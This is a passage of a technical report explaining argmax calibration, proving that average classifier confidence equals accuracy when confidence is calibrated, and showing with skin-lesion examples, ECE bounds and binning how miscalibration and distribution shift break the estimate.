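# Argmax calibration: why average confidence equals accuracy, and when distribution shift breaks the equality

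## The task: estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of skin lesions into harmless moles and several kinds of cancer. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it puts in the right class. People normally measure accuracy by comparing the classifier's predictions with labels, which are the correct answers that people have attached to a set of test inputs. When there are no labels, one of the oldest ways to estimate accuracy uses only the probabilities the classifier attaches to its own predictions. The estimate is right when those probabilities have a property called argmax calibration, but it can be badly wrong when the data change.

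Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions. Its doctors checked the predictions on 2,000 new photographs against biopsy results, and 88% were correct. A second hospital wants to use the same classifier. It has tens of thousands of photographs, but hardly any have a confirmed diagnosis, and getting one requires a specialist's time or a biopsy. The second hospital has a different camera and different patients, so the classifier's accuracy there is unknown and may not be 88%.

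Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give this sort of case as the reason for their work. They add the example of magnetic resonance imaging, where a scan's brightness values typically do not measure a fixed physical quantity, so a local hospital with its own scanning protocol often cannot tell whether a model from elsewhere still works. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that fresh labels are very expensive and time-consuming to obtain wherever people have to supply them, in medicine or elsewhere. If the data keep changing, people have to label new examples again and again. Unlabelled inputs are comparatively abundant.

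### From raw scores to an estimate

For each input, a neural-network classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. For example, if a photograph's logits are 2.0 for "mole", 1.0 for "melanoma" and 0.1 for "carcinoma", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21, and the probability vector is (0.66, 0.24, 0.10).

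The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here "mole". Choosing this class is called taking the "argmax". The confidence, $C$, is the predicted class's probability, here 0.66. With three classes, the confidence is always at least one third, because three numbers that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than that.

Here are five photographs from the first hospital, the one just described among them, with the diagnosis in the last column.

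| Photograph | Mole | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Predicted class | Confidence | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | mole | 0.66 | mole |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | melanoma | 0.95 | melanoma |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | carcinoma | 0.80 | carcinoma |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | mole | 0.55 | melanoma |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | mole | 0.90 | mole |

Four of the five predictions match the diagnosis, so the accuracy on this sample is 80%. Li and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy when one class dominates. If 98 of 100 lesions are moles, a classifier that always predicts "mole" is 98% accurate but misses every cancer. Still, accuracy is the measure most directly related to the classifier's confidences.

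The second hospital has every column of such a table except the last. The proposal is to average the confidences over its unlabelled photographs and to call the result the accuracy:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\,(C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_M)$$

where $M$ is the number of photographs. For the five above, the average confidence is 3.86 / 5, or 0.77. The reasoning is that of anyone who adds up chances. If the first prediction really has a 66% chance of being right, the second a 95% chance and so on, then one should expect 3.86 right answers among the five. That the true count was 4 proves nothing, since five photographs are far too few for a test.

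This method relies on each confidence matching how often predictions at that confidence are correct. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A classifier that meets this requirement at every level of confidence is argmax-calibrated. Softmax does not ensure calibration. Doubling all three logits of the first photograph, to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, leaves the predicted class as "mole" but raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86. Doing the same for every photograph in both hospitals raises the average confidence but leaves the accuracy unchanged, because no prediction changes. So at most one of the two classifiers, the original or the one with doubled logits, can have an average confidence equal to its accuracy. Finding out whether either does requires labels from somewhere.

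The first hospital has labels, so we can compare confidence with accuracy on its photographs. But agreement there does not by itself show that the two agree on the second hospital's photographs.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

In the standard vocabulary, each hospital is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its true class. The model was trained and calibrated on the source distribution, and the target distribution is where somebody wants to use it. A classifier's accuracy on a distribution is the probability that its predicted class equals the true class for a pair drawn from that distribution, so its source accuracy and target accuracy may differ. In the set-up of Garg and colleagues, the person making the estimate has the model, some labelled source data not used in training, and unlabelled target data. The aim is to estimate the existing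 model's accuracy on the target, not to improve the model.

A distribution shift occurs when the source and target distributions differ. We can sample a pair by drawing an input from $p(x)$ and then its class from $p(y \mid x)$, or by drawing a class from $p(y)$ and then an input from $p(x \mid y)$. The usual names for shifts depend on which of these four distributions change.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a café might predict from the temperature and the day of the week whether it will sell out of ice cream. Hot days become much more common between April and July, but a Saturday at 25 degrees ends in a sell-out just as often in either month. Garg and colleagues' definition also requires that every input possible in the target be possible in the source. If April never reached 35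 degrees but July did on several days, the April records contain nothing about such days, and the shift falls outside the definition.

A label shift is a change in class frequencies while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. For example, a clinic may see ten times as many influenza patients in January as in June, though influenza causes much the same cough and fever in both months. Because a larger share of feverish patients have influenza in January, a fever is stronger evidence of it then. So $p(y \mid x)$ changes too, by an amount that follows from the class frequencies through Bayes' rule.

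In a concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. Taken literally, this definition also covers most label shifts, so the term is most useful for changes that class frequencies do not explain. For example, a reader may start marking a newsletter they used to keep as spam, even though its sender, subject line and text are the same as before. Someone who saw only the incoming mail, and not the reader's decisions, would not notice the change.

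Real changes in data seldom fit just one of these definitions. The second hospital may use a camera whose images look like none that the first hospital took. It may also see more melanomas because it is a referral centre, and its pathologists may write "melanoma" where their colleagues elsewhere write "atypical mole". Li and colleagues concentrate on acquisition shifts, which are changes in how the images are produced, because they argue that these affect performance most directly and cause models to fail silently. An acquisition shift need not fit any of the three definitions neatly. Each definition is an assumption about how the data changed, and the unlabelled inputs alone are seldom enough to tell which assumption is true.

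### Where the idea comes from

Weather forecasters were comparing stated probabilities with outcomes long before anyone did so for deep neural networks. Meteorologists call a forecaster reliable, meaning calibrated, if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, described three experiments on temperature and rain forecasts in four offices of the US National Weather Service. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can produce such probabilities reliably. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained, however, so they don't need to infer their success rate from the forecasts alone.

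That further step came from pattern recognition, the field that studied automatic classification before the term "machine learning" took over. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, analysed systems that may decline to classify a doubtful input, and showed that the error rate of an optimal system can be calculated from its reject function. This function records how the rate of refusals depends on the threshold for refusing, and counting refusals requires no labels. The estimate by averaging is closely related. Wilcox and de Figueiredo (1978), in *Computationally Efficient Estimators for the Bayes Risk*, call it the posterior estimator. They credit Chow with first suggesting it and Fukunaga and Kessell with treating it formally, and mention that Lissack and Fu discovered it independently.

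These writers wanted to estimate the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a problem. They used it to judge how hard the problem was, for instance how easily a speech recogniser would confuse the words of one vocabulary compared with another. If one knows the true probability of each class given the input, the best prediction is the most probable class. Its chance of error on input $x$, written $r(x)$, is one minus that class's probability, or $1 - C(x)$ in the terms used above. The average of $r(x)$ over a sample estimates the Bayes risk $R$, and one minus that average is the average confidence.

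Wilcox and de Figueiredo found it interesting that this estimator ignores the labels and still has a lower variance than counting errors. With $N$ labelled inputs, the error rate found by counting has variance $R(1-R)/N$, which is $(R - R^2)/N$. The averaged risk has variance $(E[r^2] - R^2)/N$, where $E$ denotes the expected value. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, $r^2$ is at most $r$, so $E[r^2]$ is at most $R$. In the extreme case where every input has the same 20% chance of error, averaging returns exactly 20% on any sample, while counting errors on 100 inputs gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, because whether each answer is right or wrong is random.

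All of this assumes, as the authors state, that the probabilities are known. In practice, people estimated them from labelled samples. Chen and Fu (1977), in *Nonparametric Bayes Risk Estimation for Pattern Classification*, tested this approach on artificial data from two bell-shaped classes with a true Bayes risk of 13.4%. With 150 samples per class, averaging gave an estimate of 12.8% and error counting gave 7.0%. The averaged estimate varied about half as much from one set of samples to the next. They ran only five sets, and they warned that a poor setting of their density estimator could spoil the result.

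The method became ordinary practice. The statistical package SAS offers it, and SAS's *Posterior Probability Error-Rate Estimates* gives the overall error rate as one minus the average of each observation's highest class probability, which can be calculated without knowing the true classes. In remote sensing, Heikkila's *Estimation of Classifier's Performance with Error Counting* recommended the same estimate, calling it risk averaging, partly because a whole satellite image could then serve as the test set.

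Heikkila's simulations also contain an early failure. He contaminated the data used to build a classifier with 5% of extreme outliers, on a problem whose true minimum error was 25%. Error counting came out 11 percentage points too high and risk averaging 11 points too low. According to Heikkila, the outliers had stretched the classifier's estimate of each class's distribution, and the unlabelled test data did not follow that stretched distribution. Risk averaging therefore gave an error estimate below the 25% minimum, even though the classifier had probably got worse.

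Neural networks renewed interest in the question. Work from 2005 had found that they typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, so using average confidence as the estimate would have given too high a figure even without any change in the data.

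## Argmax calibration and the proof that average confidence equals accuracy

In Guo and colleagues' comparison, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy because the two were close at each confidence level. If confidence equals accuracy at every level, average confidence equals overall accuracy, as a four-line proof shows.

### The definition

Let $Y$ be the true class of an input, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $C$ the confidence. A classifier is argmax-calibrated on a distribution if

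$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every confidence level } c \text{ that occurs}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The left-hand side is the accuracy at confidence level $c$, written $a(c)$, so the condition is $a(c) = c$. This accuracy covers all predictions with confidence $c$, whether the predicted class is mole, melanoma or carcinoma.

The condition applies to groups of inputs, so the confidence can be wrong for every member of a group. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an extreme example. There are two equally common kinds of patient, a and b. A model predicts disease 1 for every a patient and disease 2 for every b patient, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is correct for 20% of the a patients and all of the b patients, so its accuracy is (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6. This equals the only confidence the model gives,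 so the model is argmax-calibrated, even though 0.6 is far too high for a patients and far too low for b patients.

This makes argmax calibration much weaker than what Wilcox and de Figueiredo assumed when they averaged known true probabilities. Some papers still define calibration in that stricter way. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) calls a classifier confidence-calibrated if, for each input, the predicted class is the most probable one and the confidence is that class's true probability. With real data we hardly ever know the true probability for a single input, so we can't check this condition, but the equality of average confidence and accuracy doesn't require it.

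Terminology varies between papers, so a claim that a model is calibrated is ambiguous without the formula. Guo and colleagues call the condition $a(c) = c$ "perfect calibration". Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, calls it argmax calibration and uses "perfectly calibrated" for a stronger condition on the whole probability vector. Gupta and Ramdas call it confidence calibration. They note that some papers measure it as "top-label-ECE", whereas their own "top-label calibration" is a stricter property.

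When classes tie for the highest probability, Wang's formula counts the prediction as correct if the true class is any of them. If the predicted probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are also the true ones, the prediction counts as correct 80% of the time, but the confidence is only 0.4. The definition works as intended only if the classifier predicts a single class. Gupta and Ramdas allow any rule for choosing between tied classes.

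The confidence also doesn't have to come from softmax. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the same definition for any score attached to a prediction, and the proof below holds for all of them. Unlike other scores in general, the highest softmax probability is always at least $1/K$ with $K$ classes, so a classifier whose accuracy at some confidence level is below $1/K$ cannot be argmax-calibrated there. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) describes such a classifier as clearly poor, since random guessing would be right $1/K$ of the time.

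### The proof

Let $\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\}$ be 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy} &= E\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\}\big] \\
&= E\big[\,E[\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\} \mid C]\,\big] \\
&= E[a(C)] \\
&= E[C] = \text{average confidence}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the average of a string of ones and zeros is the share of ones.

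The second line uses the law of total expectation, which lets us compute an average by first averaging within groups and then averaging across the groups, weighting each group by its size. Here a group is all the inputs with the same confidence.

The third line puts a name to the average within a group. Among inputs with confidence $c$, the share of correct predictions is $a(c)$.

The fourth line uses argmax calibration to replace $a(C)$ with $C$. The other three lines hold for any classifier, calibrated or not.

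*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) states in one line that average confidence equals accuracy under argmax calibration, and for this reason calls average confidence a natural predictor of accuracy.

Suppose an argmax-calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Predictions | Expected number correct | Sum of confidences |
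|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

The accuracy and the average confidence are both 800 / 1,000 = 0.80. We can fill in the last column without any labels, and calibration makes it match the column beside it. In a real sample, the number correct would vary around 800, because the equality is between expected values.

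We can also see why the totals agree by looking at individual predictions. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.6 adds 0.6 to the sum of confidences and nothing to the number correct, an excess of 0.6. A right prediction with the same confidence adds 0.6 to the sum of confidences and 1 to the number correct, a shortfall of 0.4. Average confidence equals accuracy exactly when the total excess from the wrong predictions equals the total shortfall from the right ones.

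In the table, the 200 wrong predictions contribute an excess of 120 × 0.60 + 60 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.95 = 139. The 800 right ones contribute a shortfall of 180 × 0.40 + 240 × 0.20 + 380 × 0.05 = 139. Calibration makes the excess and shortfall equal at each confidence level.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) build on this balance in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They call the average confidence on wrong predictions "overconfidence" and the average shortfall from full confidence on right predictions "underconfidence". In the table these are 139/200 = 0.695 and 139/800 = 0.174, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The ratio of overconfidence to underconfidence is 4, the same as the ratio of right to wrong predictions. Wenger and colleagues show that these two ratios are equal for any perfectly calibrated classifier. This report uses "overconfidence" in the more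 usual sense of confidence that is higher than accuracy, and the classifier in the table has none.

### What the proof takes for granted

Every probability and average in the proof refers to the same distribution, so the equality carries over from the first hospital to the second only if the calibration does.

The true class $Y$ also has to mean the same thing throughout, which is less obvious when experts disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes the label that most annotators chose from the label that one randomly drawn annotator would give. Suppose that for every photograph, 60% of pathologists would write "melanoma" and 40% "mole", and that the classifier always predicts melanoma with a confidence of 0.6. Measured against a randomly drawn pathologist, the classifier is argmax-calibrated and its accuracy is 60%. Measured against the majority vote,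 the same predictions are 100% accurate, so average confidence is 40 percentage points too low. Both accuracies are legitimate, but average confidence can match only one of them. If the classifier is calibrated against majority votes, its average confidence estimates how often it agrees with the majority.

### The converse is false

Argmax calibration guarantees that average confidence equals accuracy, but the two can also be equal without it. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75 and accuracy is (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75, even though the confidence is off by 0.10 at both levels.

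*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) has a starker example with four inputs. The method estimates a classifier's accuracy by how often other models agree with it. With only one other model, each prediction in effect gets a confidence of 1 if that model agrees and 0 if it does not. In the example, it agrees on two of the four inputs, so the estimate is 50%. The classifier does get two of the four right, so the estimate is exact. But the models agree on only one of the two inputs it gets right. Its predictions are therefore right half the time whether their confidence is 1 or 0, so the confidences carry no information about which predictions are right.

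Mean calibration is the weaker property that average confidence equals accuracy overall. It is enough for estimating overall accuracy on one fixed distribution. Argmax calibration also requires the equality to hold in any group selected by confidence alone. The classifier in the half-and-half example is not argmax-calibrated, so someone who kept only its predictions with confidence 0.9 would estimate an accuracy of 90% and get 80%. A match between average confidence and accuracy on a labelled test set is therefore only weak evidence of argmax calibration, because overconfidence at some confidence levels may have cancelled underconfidence at others.

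### How far apart the two can be

Guo and colleagues point out that perfect calibration is impossible in practice. Anyone who uses the estimate therefore needs to know how much damage a given amount of miscalibration can do.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the confidence levels, with each level weighted by how often it occurs:

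$$\text{ECE} = E\big[\,|C - a(C)|\,\big]$$

The difference $c - a(c)$, without the absolute value, is the signed gap at level $c$. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) uses its sign to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A confidence of 0.9 with an accuracy of 0.8 gives a gap of +0.1, which indicates overconfidence.

The third line of the proof, accuracy $= E[a(C)]$, needed no calibration. Subtracting it from the average confidence gives, for any classifier,

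$$\text{AC} - \text{accuracy} = E[C] - E[a(C)] = E[C - a(C)]$$

So the error of the estimate is the average signed gap. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average, but they can't cancel once we take absolute values. Hence

$$|\text{AC} - \text{accuracy}| = \big|E[C - a(C)]\big| \le E\big[\,|C - a(C)|\,\big] = \text{ECE}$$

An ECE of 0.03 on a distribution therefore guarantees that average confidence is within 3 percentage points of accuracy on that distribution. Wenger and colleagues prove this bound and show that it also holds for two stricter measures, the root mean square of the gaps and the largest gap. Those measures are never smaller than the ECE, so the ECE gives the tightest bound of the three.

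To see when the bound is reached, split the ECE into two parts. Let $O$ be the part that comes from overconfident levels and $U$ the part from underconfident ones, both counted as positive numbers. Then

$$\text{ECE} = O + U \qquad\qquad \text{AC} - \text{accuracy} = O - U$$

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the first of these equations holds exactly for two classes, and they extend the split to the predicted class when there are more. The second equation is the average signed gap again. The two totals have the same size only if $O$ or $U$ is zero, meaning all the errors have the same sign.

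In the half-and-half example, the 0.9 level gives $O = 0.05$ and the 0.6 level gives $U = 0.05$, so the ECE is 0.10 and the estimate is exact. If the accuracy is instead 0.8 at the 0.9 level and 0.5 at the 0.6 level, both levels are overconfident. The ECE is still 0.10, but the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.65, so the estimate is off by 0.10, the full ECE.

The ECE alone therefore bounds the estimate's error but doesn't give its size or direction. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that a nonzero ECE can come from a mixture of over- and underconfidence. If we know that every confidence level is overconfident, accuracy is AC minus ECE. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which is about comparing language models fairly, singles out this case because the absolute values in the ECE otherwise complicate its dependence on accuracy.

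In practice, people compute the ECE by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, then averaging the absolute differences between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Whatever the bins, the result is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy over the whole sample. This is because the signed differences, weighted in the same way, add up to the sample's average confidence minus its accuracy, so their absolute values add up to at least the size of that gap. With a single bin, the ECE equals the gap. As Wenger and colleagues note, over- and underestimates within a bin cancel, so coarse bins can hide miscalibration, but even an ECE that is too low for this reason still bounds the gap on its own sample.

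A published calibration error may also refer to the whole probability vector. Berta and colleagues study one that adds up the absolute errors of all the class probabilities. This error also gives a bound, which we can halve because the stated and the true probabilities both add up to 1. Probabilities that are too high must therefore be offset by others that are too low, so the error in any one class, including the predicted one, is at most half the total.

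In Berta and colleagues' benchmark of 168 classifiers for tabular data with 3 to 26 classes, the median of this total error was 0.057. For a classifier at the median, average confidence could therefore be wrong by at most about 2.9 percentage points. They had replaced the real labels with simulated ones so that they would know the true calibration error, and the test data were not shifted. The figure therefore roughly indicates how well the estimate can work under favourable conditions.

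### Stronger and weaker forms of calibration

Argmax calibration is one of several properties that people call calibration. Four of them form a chain, in which each implies the next.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Full-vector calibration | Among inputs with probability vector $(q_1, \dots, q_K)$, a share $q_j$ belongs to class $j$, for every $j$ |
| Top-label calibration | Among inputs with predicted class $j$ and confidence $c$, a share $c$ belongs to class $j$ |
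| Argmax calibration | Among predictions with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct |
| Mean calibration | The overall share of correct predictions equals the average confidence |

The same averaging argument proves every step. The probability vector determines both the predicted class and the confidence. Inputs with predicted class "melanoma" and confidence 0.8 may have vectors that divide the remaining 0.2 differently, but under full-vector calibration, 80% of the inputs with each vector are melanomas. The proportion is therefore also 80% across all these inputs, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. Pooling the melanoma, mole and carcinoma predictions with confidence 0.8 keeps accuracy at 80%, which gives argmax calibration. Pooling all confidence levels then gives mean calibration, as proved above.

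None of the steps can be reversed. If the true probabilities are always (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), a classifier that always gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is top-label calibrated but wrong about the other two classes. Gupta and Ramdas's two kinds of patient show that argmax calibration doesn't imply top-label calibration. The half-and-half example shows that mean calibration doesn't imply argmax calibration.

Gupta and Ramdas argue that argmax calibration is the wrong guarantee to offer a patient. A patient who hears "disease D, with probability 0.6" wants to know what fraction of people who hear that same message have disease D. Argmax calibration only concerns the fraction of correct diagnoses among everyone who heard "0.6", whatever the disease.

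The paper reports a milder version of the problem in a real network, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was almost the same. But the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one of the classes and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Chance may account for some of this spread, because nearly 92% of predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, leaving only a small share of the photographs in this range. Across four network designs, though, the calibration error that takes the predicted class into account was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

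Gupta and Ramdas prove that this second error is never smaller than the ordinary ECE. The ordinary ECE can be smaller because, as before, it lets errors for different classes cancel within a confidence level. The second error therefore also bounds the error of average confidence, but less tightly.

Their objection matters little to someone who wants only the overall accuracy. In the example with the patients, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the estimate is exactly right. The objection matters when the question is about one class. A hospital that wants to know what share of its "melanoma" predictions are right can average the confidences of those predictions, but only top-label calibration guarantees that this average equals the share.

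*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies this to classifiers that return one of two verdicts in safety checks. A small additional model scores how likely each verdict is to be correct, and the method calibrates these scores separately for the two verdicts. The average score among items with a given verdict then estimates the share of those items that were classified correctly. Weighting the two estimates by how often each verdict occurs and adding them gives an estimate of overall accuracy. The paper states that calibration is an assumption between recalibrations.

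With full-vector calibration, we could answer all these questions at once, but according to Gupta and Ramdas, achieving or checking it becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes. There are so many possible vectors that too few inputs share any one of them.

### Why calibrating each class does not give the equality

Classwise calibration, another common property, applies to each class separately. Among all inputs to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.4 for melanoma, including those for which it predicts another class, 40% should be melanomas, and likewise for every other probability and class. This property is not part of the chain between full-vector and mean calibration.

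With three classes, the highest probability can be miscalibrated even if the probabilities for each class are calibrated. This can't happen with two classes, because one probability determines the other, which makes classwise calibration the same as full-vector calibration.

Suppose a classifier produces the following three probability vectors, and the true class probabilities for the inputs behind them are as shown.

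| Stated probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |

To treat the three classes alike, we also include each row with its entries shifted cyclically by one and two places in both columns. The first row, for example, also occurs as (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), with true probabilities (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with true probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). This gives nine equally likely predictions. Each class gets every entry in the table exactly once, so the calibration check is the same for every class.

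| Stated probability for the class | True probabilities where it occurs | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.1 |

Every average equals the stated probability, so all three classes are perfectly calibrated. But the confidence is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, each a third of the time, so the average confidence is 0.500. The predicted class is right with probability 0.5, 0.5 or 0.6, so the accuracy is 1.6 / 3, or 0.533.

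The problem arises when the classifier assigns a probability of 0.4. Sometimes it assigns this to the leading class, which is then correct 50% of the time, and sometimes to the runner-up, which is then correct 30% of the time. Classwise calibration pools the two cases, and the pooled rate of 40% matches the prediction. Average confidence uses only the leading class, for which 0.4 is too low.

Accuracy can also be lower than average confidence. If the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), every class is still calibrated, but accuracy falls to 0.467 while average confidence stays at 0.500.

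So a low classwise calibration error, which some papers report instead of the ECE, puts no comparable limit on the error of average confidence. The classwise error is zero in both versions of the example. Classwise calibration does guarantee, by the law of total expectation, that the average probability given to melanoma equals the share of melanomas. This is useful for estimating how common a disease is, but it doesn't give the classifier's accuracy.

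### Calibration does not make a classifier useful

A classifier can be argmax-calibrated even if its confidences give no information about individual predictions. In the simplest case, from Wenger and colleagues, a classifier always returns a confidence of 0.5 on a problem with two equally common classes. It is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

The same trick works at any accuracy. If we replace every confidence from the classifier that was right on 88% of the first hospital's photographs with 0.88, the only confidence level is 0.88, and the accuracy at that level is 88%. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which studies programs that check whether a system's safety assumptions still hold, describes this as a way to "cheat" on calibration measures. A monitor that always gives the average probability scores well on these measures but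 doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad.

A classifier can satisfy even full-vector calibration, the strictest condition in the chain, without distinguishing one lesion from another. If 98% of lesions are moles and the two cancers make up 1% each, the classifier that always predicts "mole" meets this condition by giving (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for every photograph.

These classifiers lack sharpness, which Wenger and colleagues describe as confidences close enough to 0 or 1 to be informative. The earlier classifier with 1,000 predictions has an average confidence of 0.80, as does an equally accurate classifier that assigns 0.80 to every prediction. A doctor using the first could accept the 400 predictions at 0.95 and re-examine the 300 at 0.60, but would have no basis for choosing which of the second's predictions to re-examine.

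*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* therefore recommends reporting other measures alongside calibration. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right prediction, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Both classifiers have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score is 0.139 for the one with three confidence levels and 0.160 for the one with a constant confidence of 0.80.

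On a fixed distribution, the equality holds regardless of sharpness, so even the constant classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. But the second hospital would learn nothing from that average. If every prediction has a confidence of 0.88, the average over any set of photographs is 0.88, even if the new camera causes half the predictions to be wrong.

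## Calibrating on labelled data and computing the estimate

The proof needs an argmax-calibrated classifier, and training alone seldom produces one. To calibrate a classifier and check the result, we need labelled source data that played no part in its training. The first hospital has such data, its 2,000 photographs with biopsy results, and can proceed in five steps:

1. Split the 2,000 photographs at random into a calibration set and a check set, say of 1,000 each.
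2. On the calibration set, plot accuracy against confidence and compute the ECE.
3. If confidence and accuracy disagree, fit a correction to the confidences on the same set.
4. Apply the correction to the check set and compare confidence with accuracy there.
5. Apply the correction to the unlabelled photographs and average their confidences.

The training photographs can't replace the labelled ones. Guo and colleagues explain that once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Confidence and accuracy both approach 100% on the training set, so the network looks calibrated there. On new inputs, accuracy is lower but confidence stays high. In one of their training runs on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the loss, so it got better at picking the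 class even as its probabilities got worse.

The check set has to be separate from the calibration set for a similar reason. A correction fitted to 1,000 photographs partly fits chance features of those photographs, so it will appear to work better on them than it does on new ones.

Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 images for calibration on CIFAR and 25,000 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. That assumption fails in the last step if the second hospital's photographs come from a different distribution than the first's. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that a correction fitted on source data can make calibration worse under a severe shift.

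### The reliability diagram and the ECE

To keep the arithmetic short, take 200 labelled photographs, none with a confidence below 0.5, and sort them into five bins by confidence.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Signed gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 13 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
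| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 28 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | +0.10 | +0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80 | 0.95 | 68 | 0.85 | +0.10 | +0.040 |

A reliability diagram plots one point per row, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence. Wang reverses the two sides by mistake, so it helps to check the axes before reading a diagram. In this example the curve starts slightly above the diagonal and ends well below it.

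The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents. A large gap in a bin with three photographs matters little, while a small gap in a bin with half of them matters a lot. Guo and colleagues therefore drew a histogram of the confidences above each diagram. The ECE takes the counts into account by weighting each absolute gap by the bin's share of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.005 + 0 + 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.040 = 0.075$$

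The signed values in the last column add up to 0.065, which is the average confidence, 0.82, minus the accuracy, 0.755. If the hospital estimated accuracy by averaging these confidences without correcting them, the estimate would be 6.5 percentage points too high.

### How bins and small samples distort the ECE

The ECE of 0.075 depends on where we drew the bin boundaries. With only two bins, 0.5–0.8 and 0.8–1.0, underconfidence at the bottom of the lower bin cancels some of the overconfidence next to it, and the ECE drops to 0.065. More bins would prevent this but leave fewer photographs in each, so chance alone would produce gaps between confidence and accuracy.

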